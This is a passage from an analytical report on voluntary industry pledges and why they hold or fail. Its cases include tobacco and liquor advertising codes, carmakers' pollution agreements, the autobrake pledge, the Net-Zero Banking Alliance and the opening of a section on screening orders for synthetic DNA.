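The industry did better in Congress. The chairman of the House commerce committee persuaded the FTC to postpone its order so that legislators could take up the matter. In 1965, senators friendly to the industry argued for giving the companies a chance to show what they could do with their code. The law Congress passed that July required only a mild caution on the side of each pack. It also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969.

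Pontius thinks the code helped win that delay, though he calls it a hollow victory because the government had now officially accepted that smoking might be dangerous. Doctors and scientists also testified for the industry, and broadcasters and advertisers opposed the warnings too, so nobody can say how much the code contributed. The code had not satisfied the campaigners, so if it helped, it did so by giving legislators a reason to wait, which is one of the ways the public can lose in the model.

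Legislators may also have overestimated such codes. The National Association of Broadcasters had its own rules against cigarette commercials that appealed to the young. *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media* (Sherman, 2021) reports that Warren Braren, the former manager of the association's code office in New York, told Congress in 1969 that the association had deliberately misled legislators about how well these rules worked. Networks and advertising agencies regularly overruled his staff, and some tobacco companies had never signed up.

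In February 1969, a few months before the bar on the FTC was due to expire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, threatened to ban cigarette commercials. In July the manufacturers offered to end all their television and radio advertising by September 1970. This fits the model, in which a stronger threat can bring a larger concession. Congress still passed a ban, which took effect on 1 January 1971.

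The manufacturers involved Congress because they worried that broadcasters would accuse them of collusion if they all withdrew their advertisements together, so they asked for protection from competition law. They also expected the ban to save them a great deal of money, thought it might freeze each brand's market share, and hoped it would reduce the number of anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had to air free of charge. Those messages did become much rarer. Cigarette advertising in magazines more than doubled within a month of the ban, and in 1972 Americans smoked 554 billion cigarettes, 3% more than the year before.

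### How the cigarette code lapsed

Time reported that Lorillard, one of the smaller manufacturers, had openly rejected the code's limits on tar and nicotine claims and shortly afterwards launched a low-tar brand called True. The government had made this easier. In March 1966 the FTC sent the same letter to the major manufacturers and the code's administrator (Federal Register, 2008). According to a paper by FTC staff, published by the National Cancer Institute, the commission had begun encouraging companies to tell smokers how much tar and nicotine their brands delivered.

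Smaller companies had broken ranks before, between 1952 and 1954, when several of them advertised their filters by playing on smokers' fear of cancer. These advertisements reminded people that cigarettes might kill them. Sales per person fell by 8.9% over 1953 and 1954. According to the FTC working paper, the two largest companies, with 59% of the market, avoided such advertising. A company with 6% of the market, as Lorillard had in 1952, bears little of a fall in total sales but gets all the sales it takes from rivals. One small company, Brown and Williamson, even increased its sales in 1954.

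Most of the code's erosion was less public. Richards and colleagues found that the companies quietly dismantled its enforcement soon after adopting the code, and omitted enforcement from the 1990 revision. They also found regular violations of the main provisions, in letter and in spirit. The lack of enforcement provisions in the 1990 text is easier to verify than violations of the code's spirit, which are partly a matter of opinion. The companies kept citing the code as proof that they advertised responsibly and needed no further regulation. In 1991 they spent $4.6 billion on advertising and promotion, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994).

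Congress passed a much broader tobacco law in 2009. Cigarette makers then used that law to argue against other restrictions, citing it in *Defendants' Motion for Vacatur* as a reason for a court to cancel its orders against them.

### The distillers' ban

American distillers promised to stay off radio in 1936 and off television in 1948. No federal law required either promise. A spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, told The Christian Science Monitor that no documents explain the origin of the broadcast advertising ban (*Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*). She said distillers had only recently regained their licences after Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that ended in 1933, and were politically weak.

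The television ban probably did distillers little harm at first, since few American homes had a set in 1948, but the harm grew as television became the main place to advertise. Beer and wine makers had made no such promise, and a drinker who saw only beer commercials might buy beer instead of whiskey. In Bourbon+'s *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?*, a speaker presenting the spirits industry's view recalls that brewers advertised more on television in the late 1980s and the 1990s while spirits lost market share. By 1996, spirits sales had been falling for 15 years. Changing tastes may explain some of the decline, but according to the Cato Institute, distillers had resented the brewers' freedom for years.

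That freedom also limited the ban's benefit to the public, because children still saw commercials for alcohol. The distillers were giving up more and more to keep a promise that protected few people and earned them little goodwill.

Seagram, one of the largest distillers, broke the ban in small steps. In autumn 1995 an advertising agency began asking cable networks whether they would carry a campaign for a Seagram brand. In March 1996 Seagram ran a whiskey commercial during a little-watched equestrian event on cable. In June it ran the same commercial on a broadcast station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The company received about 100 calls with mixed opinions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. It then moved on to other stations. It justified the breach by arguing that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions.

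Allied Domecq had already been advertising Presidente brandy for about five years when Seagram's commercial aired, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. But Seagram's was the first by a major American liquor company on an English-language station since the ban began, which made it hard for its rivals to overlook. On 7 November the Distilled Spirits Council dropped the ban for everyone, according to the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper.

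The other distillers knew about the breach at once, but they had no good way to punish it. They could retaliate by advertising too, which many of them probably wanted to do anyway. If they kept their promise, they would lose customers to Seagram as well as to the brewers.

The threat of a law was also weak. Representative Joseph Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed a ban on liquor commercials and asked the FCC to investigate them. Legal experts told the Los Angeles Times they could not recall the commission ever intervening in television advertising without specific instructions from Congress. When the FCC considered an inquiry the following year, two commissioners supported it, one short of the three votes needed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC deadlocks on inquiry into liquor advertising on TV*.

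The courts had also made a law harder to pass. In 1996, in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island*, the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on advertising liquor prices. The Reporters Committee attributes the council's decision partly to a Supreme Court ruling, probably this one. The ruling came in May, after Seagram's first commercial, so it explains the council's decision better than it explains the original breach. In the example above, where a campaign costs 30 and a law is worth 100, firms don't need a code once the chance of a law falls to 30%.

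The big broadcast networks held out longer. In December 2001 NBC agreed to carry liquor commercials, under a deal with the British company Diageo that began with four months of messages against alcohol abuse. By then such commercials had appeared on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes, according to the Reporters Committee. Members of Congress objected, and NBC abandoned the plan in March 2002. Broadcasters had more to fear from Washington than distillers did, because their stations need federal licences.

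### Customers, young people and bystanders

Cigarettes and spirits do much of their harm to the people who buy them, and both codes were mainly about keeping young people from starting. They are therefore limited evidence about harm to outsiders, who cannot put pressure on a company by buying less. Many smokers cut back after the Surgeon General's report, but the pressure did not last. Manufacturers shipped 29 billion cigarettes in February 1964 and 44 billion in April, almost 5% more than in April 1963, according to Time's *Tobacco*. Addiction makes it hard for smokers to stay away from cigarettes, and children may not understand the risk.

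The advertising codes also differ from pollution pledges in how they could protect bystanders. A factory filter reduces fumes directly, whereas a cigarette commercial harms a bystander only if it leads someone to smoke nearby. Even perfect compliance with the codes might have done little for bystanders, so the codes' failure does not show that a pledge to install safety equipment would fail too.

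Bystanders also played almost no part in the debate over the cigarette code. The Surgeon General did not issue a report suggesting that second-hand smoke was dangerous until 1972, a year after cigarette commercials went off the air. Laws restricting where people could smoke then protected non-smokers. In 1975 Minnesota became the first state to require businesses and restaurants to set aside non-smoking areas.

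## Carmakers' agreements on pollution

Exhaust fumes harm everyone who lives near a busy road, including people who have never owned a car. A driver's own car adds almost nothing to the pollution they breathe, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for a cleaner one. Carmakers in the United States, and later in Germany, agreed among themselves to hold back on cleaner technology, and an agreement of this kind is easier to keep than a promise to do more for outsiders.

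The repeated game described earlier, in which a firm that broke a safety pledge saved 3 a year on safeguards and gained 2 in sales, helps to explain why. If the firms instead agree not to install the safeguards, a firm that breaks the pact has to spend 3, and it comes out ahead only if its cleaner product brings in more than that. If customers don't care, the pact holds even when nobody checks and nobody would retaliate.

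Firms still have a reason to make a pact in that case. Once one firm makes a cleaner product, legislators can see what is possible and may require it of everyone. An inventor with a good patent might welcome such a law, because rivals would have to buy the device. The American carmakers' agreement dealt with both dangers.

### The American smog agreement

In the early 1950s a chemist, Arie Haagen-Smit, traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. Much of the evidence about how carmakers responded comes from a confidential Justice Department memorandum, which Representative Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971). Officials wrote it to recommend criminal charges, so it gives only one side, and no trial tested its claims, but it quotes the companies' documents at length.

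In 1955 the carmakers signed an agreement, through their trade association, to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. If one company bought such a patent from an outsider for more than $300, the others could use it by sharing the cost. An outside inventor therefore effectively faced a single buyer. In January 1958 the association's engineering committee reaffirmed that the industry would make one announcement and choose one adoption date for any device it decided to use. A company that developed a successful device would have to share it, wait to adopt it alongside its rivals, and give up individual credit for it.

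The companies also saw little profit in exhaust controls. Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, confirmed to a grand jury that when he went to Detroit to ask about the controls, a senior official asked him whether the device would sell more cars. Mother Jones (2000) quotes Hahn as complaining in 1968: "If one wouldn't put the devices on, the others wouldn't either."

One of the devices was very cheap. Cars of the 1950s released fumes into the air from the crankcase, the housing at the bottom of the engine. A tube and a valve could send these fumes back into the engine to burn. Ate Up With Motor's *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*, a history of the device, notes that the US Army had used it on trucks in the Second World War and that it added $5.40 to the price of a 1961 Chevrolet. In federal tests of 13 cars, crankcase fumes made up between a quarter and a third of hydrocarbon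 emissions, depending on the engine.

General Motors learned in 1959 how much crankcase fumes contributed to pollution. The carmakers' 1955 agreement did not cover crankcases, so General Motors could have fitted a control device on its own. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to crankcases, and a Cadillac engineer told a colleague to keep the device confidential until the joint announcement.

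On 30 November 1959, the industry said it would fit the device to its 1961 cars in California. An American Motors executive had explained the timing in a memo two weeks earlier, saying that testing was unfinished but an early announcement might slow regulation and deter the governor from calling a special session of the legislature. The governor called the session anyway, and legislators created a board to enforce limits on exhaust. Drivers in other states had to wait for the 1963 models, although engineers at several companies had thought in January 1961 that they could equip all their 1962 cars.

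Members sometimes sought publicity on their own. Ford publicised an exhaust catalyst in 1957 and a crankcase system in 1962 without warning the others. Chrysler won attention by meeting California's exhaust standard with changes to its engines. A 1962 American Motors letter described a General Motors proposal for more publicity as possibly a "veiled threat" to drown Chrysler out. Publicity cost these companies little and could improve their image, so it was more tempting than fitting expensive devices to every car.

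Companies outside the agreement had the opposite interest, because they could sell pollution-control devices only if carmakers had to use them. According to Time's *Autos*, the government alleged that car executives had said it was technologically impossible to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that they later installed the controls only because outside firms had developed similar equipment.

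The government filed a civil suit in January 1969. A grand jury had sat for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and in October they settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The decree, reprinted in State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), barred the companies from jointly delaying devices, restricting publicity about them or exchanging confidential research on them. It also required the companies to license their existing shared patents for free.

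Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage joint work on pollution, which the government itself had encouraged. The court later made some allowance for this in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which permitted joint research but kept the ban on joint delay for another five years.

People who had breathed the smog got nothing from the settlement. States and cities asked the courts to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars at their own expense. A federal judge dismissed 34 cases in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), reasoning that competition law protects competition among sellers and that these plaintiffs were really complaining of a nuisance. The plaintiffs had not tried to prove any specific delay in developing the controls, so the cases ended without a finding on how much extra smog the agreement had caused.

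### Europe's promise of 140 grams

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers followed with the same target for 2009, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The Commission said it would propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the reasons were outside ACEA's control.

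The table compares the averages with a steady path from the 1995 level to 140 grams. The 1995 and 2004 figures come from the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2006), and the 2008 figure comes from its *Air pollution* (2010). Just Auto's *CO2 emissions from new cars falling in Europe* gives the Commission's figure for 2002, and Inter Press Service's *European carmakers taken to task over warming* gives the one for 2006. The 2003 figure is calculated from the 11.8% fall since 1995 reported in IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

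| Year | Average (grams per km) | Steady path to 140 | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | 186 | All new cars |
| 2002 | 165 | 161 | ACEA members' cars |
| 2003 | 164 | 158 | All new cars |
| 2004 | 163 | 154 | All new cars |
| 2006 | 160 | 147 | ACEA members' cars |
| 2008 | 153.5 | 140 | All new cars |

The rows do not all cover the same cars, and the 2008 figure would be about a gram lower if officials had applied the same correction as in earlier years. Even so, the industry delivered only about 70% of the cut it had promised. Emissions ended up higher than an anonymous Commission source had forecast in the middle of the decade, when the source told Just Auto, in *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*, that carmakers would overshoot "by a little bit", at 145 to 148 grams.

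An easy interim target helped hide the problem. ACEA had to reach 165 to 170 grams by 2003, which meant cutting 15 to 20 grams in the first eight years and leaving 25 to 30 for the last five. The Commission found that ACEA's members had reached this range by 2000, yet by 2002 they were behind the steady pace needed to meet the final target. The Commission had said it would judge progress mainly by the 2003 figure, so the carmakers passed the main test before the larger cuts were due. Checking was also slow, and Transport & Environment, a campaign group, complained that officials would not publish the 2004 data until about 20 months after the year ended.

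A deeper weakness was that the promise applied only to the industry average and assigned no share to any company. If a carmaker with 10% of sales cut its cars' emissions by 20 grams, the average fell by only 2 grams. That company paid the full cost of the cut, and if the others did nothing, it would face the same threat of a law as they did. When the average was 153.5 grams, no one could identify a cheat, because even a company whose cars emitted 180 grams had broken no promise of its own.

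Carmakers could find out how much fuel a rival's cars used, but they had no agreed figure to compare it with. In the repeated game, this is like setting the chance of detection, *p*, to zero. A pledge then holds only if each firm would keep it even without fear of retaliation.

The carmakers blamed cost, and ACEA warned after the early cuts that further progress would be far harder and could be expensive. This is plausible because part of the early progress came from selling more diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide than similar petrol ones, and a company can make that switch only once. But the carmakers had chosen the target themselves, along with a schedule that put off most of the work. The Commission's exception for causes outside ACEA's control left room for further excuses, such as buyers wanting bigger cars or governments not taxing those cars more heavily.

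The Commission acknowledged in February 2007 that the pledge had failed and proposed a law that December, according to WordDisk's *ACEA agreement*. The law, adopted in 2009, gave each manufacturer its own limit, so a company got full credit for its own cuts. The new goal was an average of 130 grams by 2015. Europe had originally wanted 120 grams by 2005, a target it had postponed three times by 2007 (Transport & Environment, 2007). The pledge may have sped up some improvements, but the industry went more than a decade without a binding limit.

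### The German diesel cartel

DieselNet considers the pledge an important reason why Europeans bought more diesel cars. Diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, so the pledge reduced one harm to outsiders but increased the need to control another. Carmakers could break these gases down by spraying AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but drivers don't notice the cleaner exhaust, only the inconvenience of a larger tank or more frequent refills.

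Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche all had technology that could clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, and they agreed not to compete on it. They discussed it at frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). A company that wants a better reputation can normally do more than the law requires, but under this agreement none of the five would.

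In July 2021 the Commission fined the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. All five companies admitted taking part. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) reports that the Commission had never before fined companies solely for agreeing to restrict a technical development.

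Daimler paid no fine because it had told the Commission about the cartel. The offer of immunity makes a pact risky even when it suits every member, because any of them could confess first and leave the others to pay hundreds of millions of euros. A safety pledge rarely has an enforcer that rewards a member for reporting that the others have skimped. But the carmakers' fines came almost seven years after the cartel ended and did nothing to clean the exhaust of cars already on the road.

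### A promise that carmakers kept

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new cars by the reporting year that began in September 2022. These systems brake when sensors detect an imminent crash. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, set out the promise in *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016). IIHS is a research institute funded by insurers.

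All 20 carmakers kept the autobrake pledge, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), which counted a company as compliant once more than 95% of its light vehicles had automatic braking. Unlike ACEA's members, each company had its own target. Each also reported its progress every year, and IIHS published the results by name. Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products for buyers, helped monitor the companies.

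Publicity did not make every carmaker act quickly. Ten companies had met the target by August 2020, but five still had automatic emergency braking on fewer than half their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Several of the slower companies caught up only as the deadline approached. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reported that Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, went from 43% to more than 95% in one year.

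Such a quick change suggests that the system did not cost much to add. The standard was also modest. A car could pass by slowing by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 in both, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*. But cost does not explain why Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover finished only in the final year, since their customers would hardly have noticed the price of a few sensors.

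Safety ratings probably helped too, since a carmaker that left out automatic emergency braking could lose buyers who consult IIHS's ratings of new cars. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* reported that Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo met the target three years early. They might have fitted the brakes without any pledge, but almost every carmaker in the market had signed, so there is no group of non-signers to compare them with.

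Carmakers kept the crankcase device off most cars in the United States until the 1963 models, although it cost about $5 and anyone could check for it under the bonnet. This suggests that low cost and easy checking are not enough for self-policing to work. Unlike automatic brakes, which protect the people who pay for them, the device mainly benefited everyone who breathed the air.

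## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a group of banks that promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of the companies and projects they financed, and to bring their lending and investments in line with net zero by 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The alliance began in April 2021 and closed in October 2025. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

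### What the banks promised

UNEP FI, the finance arm of the UN Environment Programme, launched the alliance on 21 April 2021, the day before a climate summit that President Biden hosted. It belonged to a wider coalition under Mark Carney, then a UN climate envoy. That coalition also came to include alliances for insurers and asset managers.

The table shows how the membership changed. The 2021 figures come from UNEP FI and UNEP FI (2021). The January 2025 figures come from the Reuters article *Exodus by Wall Street banks from climate group worries advocates* (Jessop, Withers and Azhar), and the April figures come from ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. The last figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024).

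| Date | Members | Members' total assets |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 43 | $28.5 trillion |
| July 2021 | 53 | $37 trillion |
| Early January 2025, after five large American banks had left | 142 | $64 trillion |
| April 2025 | 128 | $47 trillion |
| October 2025 | 120 | Not given |

The alliance's formal terms were demanding. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, call it one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, perhaps the strictest. A new member had 18 months to set its first targets, for 2030 or sooner. Within three years it had to set targets for all or most of nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, power, steel and transport, and within four years an outside body had to check its targets. Each bank had its own targets, so outsiders could in principle tell which banks had missed theirs. The European carmakers' promise of 140 grams had no targets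 for individual companies.

The penalties were much weaker. The alliance could remove a bank that did not report its progress, but Sastry and colleagues found no clear penalty for a bank that reported it had failed. Progress was also hard to check because it depended on the emissions of thousands of borrowers, many of which published no figures.

### Why clients and investors did not price the harm

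Banks emit little carbon dioxide themselves, but they lend to oil companies that sell fuel for other people to burn. The carbon dioxide from that fuel warms the planet for generations. Many of the people who will suffer from the heat and floods have not been born yet or live in countries where the banks do no business, so they cannot put pressure on the banks by moving their accounts.

A bank's clients have little reason to act for the outsiders who bear the risk. An oil company wants a cheap loan, and if one bank refuses, the company can ask another. The bank that refused loses its fee, and the company may emit as much as before.

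Investors demand higher returns from high-emission companies, according to research that Kacperczyk and Peydró cite. But they charge for risks to their own money, such as a future carbon law, not for harm to other people. Banks have even less reason to look far ahead. In Kacperczyk and Peydró's sample, a typical syndicated loan (a large loan that several banks share) ran for about five years, so lenders are repaid long before most of the climate damage occurs. In a European study that Sastry and colleagues cite, banks that had made climate commitments charged borrowers with much higher emissions for their size an extra 0.0155 percentage points of interest, or €15,500 a year on a €100 million loan.

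Investors who care about the climate often rely on ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. After the alliance began, its members' ratings rose by about 0.6 of a notch on average (one notch is the step from AA to AAA). Sastry and colleagues looked only at members in this analysis, so other banks' ratings may have risen too. If joining caused the rise, investors were rewarding banks for the promise before anyone knew whether the banks would keep it.

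### Did members change their lending?

The best evidence comes from the European Central Bank's register of company loans in the euro area, which includes nearly every borrower that owes a bank more than €25,000. Sastry and colleagues used data from 2018 to 2023 to compare 34 banking groups that joined the alliance with 297 that did not.

A fall in members' lending to oil companies would prove little by itself, because the companies might have wanted to borrow less. The Japan Times (2024) reported that members had cut lending to the sectors they targeted by 20% since 2018, but that banks outside the alliance had cut theirs by just as much. Sastry and colleagues therefore estimated what economists call a triple difference:

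*(change in members' lending to targeted sectors − change in their other lending) − (the same difference at non-members)*

If members and non-members both cut lending to oil companies by 20% and other lending by 5%, the result is zero. The strictest version compares members and non-members lending to the same company in the same year, so that changes in how much the company wanted to borrow do not distort the result.

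| Outcome after a bank joined | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to sectors the bank had targeted | +1% | −3% to +5% |
| Lending to mining, oil and gas companies in the euro area | −1% | −13% to +12% |
| Chance of starting to lend to a new company in a targeted sector | +3 points | 0 to +6 points |
| Interest rate for targeted sectors | −0.02 points | −0.08 to +0.05 points |
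| Borrowers' verified emissions | −1% | −7% to +5% |

The estimate in the first row is the most convincing because it rules out all but a very small cut. The estimate for mining, oil and gas is much less certain, although separate data on members' worldwide lending to those industries also showed no retreat. Members' borrowers were no more likely than others to set climate targets. Members increased their finance for renewable power somewhat faster than other banks did, but they started from a lower level and did not speed up after joining.

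Sastry and colleagues conclude that the pledges did not meaningfully change what banks did. Their evidence supports this for lending but is weaker for emissions, where the data cover only 844 companies over five years and cannot rule out a fall of as much as 7%. Most members had joined in 2021 and were working towards 2030, so a study that ends in 2023 might also be too early to detect a change. The sample has no American banks, which were the first to leave the alliance.

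Earlier promises seem to have had more effect on lending. Kacperczyk and Peydró studied 2,216 companies worldwide between 2013 and 2018, when a few banks had promised to set climate targets through a separate scheme, the Science Based Targets initiative. Companies that had borrowed from these banks and whose emissions were one standard deviation above average ended up with 5.5% less debt than similar companies without such ties, and invested about 4% less. The debt estimate shrinks and loses statistical significance when companies are compared within narrower industries. More important for outsiders, the companies' emissions had not fallen relative to those of similar companies up to three years later. Their environmental ratings did improve, mainly because they talked more about future opportunities such as clean technology.

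Defenders of the alliance credit it with better information. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that promotes green investment, saw banks' climate reports improving and starting to share a common structure, though it thought banks' claims to be in line with net zero still needed work. The defenders' argument has some merit, since Sastry and colleagues could test banks against their own targets only because the alliance had made them name the sectors. *The Economics of Net Zero Banking* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) adds that some loans to polluters may pay for long-term changes that do not cut emissions at first. But better reports help people harmed by warming only if investors or governments act on the reports.

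### Six exits in 32 days

Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo left on 20 December and Bank of America on 31 December, according to Texas Scorecard, and Citi also left before the end of the year. Morgan Stanley followed on 2 January 2025, and JPMorgan was the last of the six largest American banks to leave, on 7 January. None gave an explicit reason, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

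Republican officials had been attacking the alliance for about two years. They argued that banks might be breaking competition law by jointly reducing lending to fossil-fuel companies. All six banks had faced investigations by 14 state attorneys general and 12 state heads of agriculture, according to Banking Dive. House Republicans investigated Climate Action 100+, a similar group for investors, and counted more than 70 departures from it.

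Texas could apply more direct pressure through a law that bars public bodies from doing business with companies that boycott oil and gas. Ken Paxton, the Texas Attorney General, began reviewing several alliance members in October 2023. The Bond Buyer reported that Wells Fargo could have lost the right to underwrite bonds for the state and its local governments. When Wells Fargo left the alliance, Paxton closed his review of the bank and urged the others to follow. He closed his reviews of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan after they left too. As an outside enforcer working against the pledge, Paxton could see which banks belonged and make membership costly, while the alliance could hardly monitor its members' lending or penalize them for it.

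Still, the banks under review in Texas had stayed for more than a year. American banks had also threatened to leave in September 2022, under a Democratic president. A UN campaign that accredited the alliance had set strict rules on phasing out fossil fuels, and the banks were concerned about legal risks. Those rules were gone by February 2023, when Triodos, a Dutch member bank, complained about their removal. The weaker rules were enough to keep the American banks in. The election probably made the difference in 2024, because federal officials could now join the states' campaign.

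Profits from fossil fuels explain the timing less well. Jessop and colleagues reported an finding by the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a think tank, that each of the five banks that had left by early January earned more in December from arranging fossil-fuel finance than green finance. But nothing suggests that this was new. If American members had kept lending as before, as the European ones did, they would have gained little business by leaving. Profits may instead explain why they did not fight to stay. In Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and activists similarly argue that the alliances had never made much business sense and that the banks needed little pushing to leave.

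The last explanation is that no bank wanted to be the only big American member left. Carsten Brinkschulte, who runs a wildfire-detection company, told the news site ESG Dive, in comments that Banking Dive carried, that the exits might be a "psychological lemmings movement". He had no inside knowledge, but a small example shows how this could work. Suppose membership is worth 9 a year to one bank and 10 to each of five others, and political attacks cost the group 48 a year, which the remaining members share equally. Each bank's share is 8, so all six stay. Even if the first bank left, the others' shares would rise only to 9.6 and they would still stay. If an election then raises the total to 57, each of the six banks' shares becomes 9.5 and the first bank leaves. The other five would have stayed in a group of six, but its departure raises their shares to 11.4, so they leave too. In the earlier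 model of stable coalitions, departures stop once the group is small enough, whereas here each departure makes staying worse for the remaining members.

The gaps between exits shortened from two weeks to a few days, as this example would predict. But Trump's inauguration on 20 January gave the banks a shared deadline, which would have had the same effect. The banks' locations are more informative than the timing. Five large Canadian banks left within weeks and Japanese banks followed, but most of the 80 European members stayed for the time being, so fear of being last was not enough by itself to empty the alliance. It seems to have influenced banks with a lot to lose in the United States, which could include foreign banks, since Texas had also been reviewing an arm of the Royal Bank of Canada.

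BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was more open about its reasons when it left the asset managers' alliance in January 2025. It told clients that membership had exposed it to legal inquiries from public officials. That alliance suspended its activities within days of BlackRock's exit.

### Looser rules, then closure

After the American exits, the alliance weakened its rules, even though European banks had complained that American members were blocking stronger ones, according to Patrick McCully of the campaign group Reclaim Finance. On 15 April 2025 the remaining members voted to turn the alliance's main requirements into recommendations, as Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* describes. Banks no longer had to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C, only to "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5 degrees". According to BankTrack, another campaign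 group, the alliance also dropped an upcoming requirement that targets include capital-markets business, such as helping companies to issue bonds.

*Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* (Furness, 2025) reports that the alliance's chair told Reuters the new rules reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy. Economists at ABN AMRO, a Dutch member, noted that continued warming had made 1.5°C harder to reach, and thought a looser goal might allow banks from high-emission countries such as China and India to join. Triodos called the rules "watered down" and left the same day. The chair said that 90% of members had supported the changes, but each bank's vote was secret, so customers and campaigners could not hold any individual bank responsible.

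He also hoped that looser rules would attract more banks. Between January and April the alliance had lost a tenth of its members and more than a quarter of their combined assets, and the vote did not reverse the decline. On 27 August the alliance paused its work and asked members whether to replace membership with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025). Members agreed, and the alliance closed immediately on 3 October, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The asset managers' alliance survived, but later that month it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

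### What banks did with their own targets

A bank could leave the alliance and keep its targets, and most of the large American banks said they would keep theirs. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025) reported that Wells Fargo had dropped its goals for 2030 and 2050, while the other five banks still had theirs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers those remaining targets too weak to meet global climate goals.

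In Southeast Asia, where American officials have less influence, banks said they would carry on with their decarbonisation efforts. CIMB of Malaysia told Eco-Business that it would keep updating the alliance's guidance (*As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*), and Singapore Law Watch reported that Singapore's banks were going ahead with their plans.

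Banks that keep their targets may still miss them. McCully expected some of the banks that left to weaken their policies without announcing it. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already told shareholders in 2024 that the bank would use the word "commitment" "much more reservedly" to distinguish its aspirations from binding promises.

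## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have promised, as the banks did, to turn down some business to protect outsiders. Many of them, unlike the banks, have also asked for a law that would hold every competitor to the same promise.

A customer sends a genetic sequence to a DNA synthesis company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop medicines and improve crops. According to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), about four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control a large part of the bulk market, while dozens of smaller ones specialise in DNA that is long or hard to make.

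Someone could order DNA from a virus or toxin and use it to hurt people. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this worry to 2002, when scientists in New York State built poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a tiny fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be harmless, and had it sent to a house in London.

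If synthetic DNA were used to start an epidemic, almost everyone who fell ill would be outside the industry, and the company that sold the DNA might not have to compensate them. Rose, Alexanian and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, find it unclear who would be liable, except for some exports. The industry would suffer mainly through damage to its shared reputation. Some researchers think the risk is small, because making a pathogen takes practical skills that a DNA order does not supply, and they regard screening as largely for show.

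### The consortium and its protocol

Seven companies formed the first industry group in 2006 to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible rules. A loosely worded 2004 law had made it a serious crime to make smallpox virus, and suppliers feared they could break it by filling an innocent order. The group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

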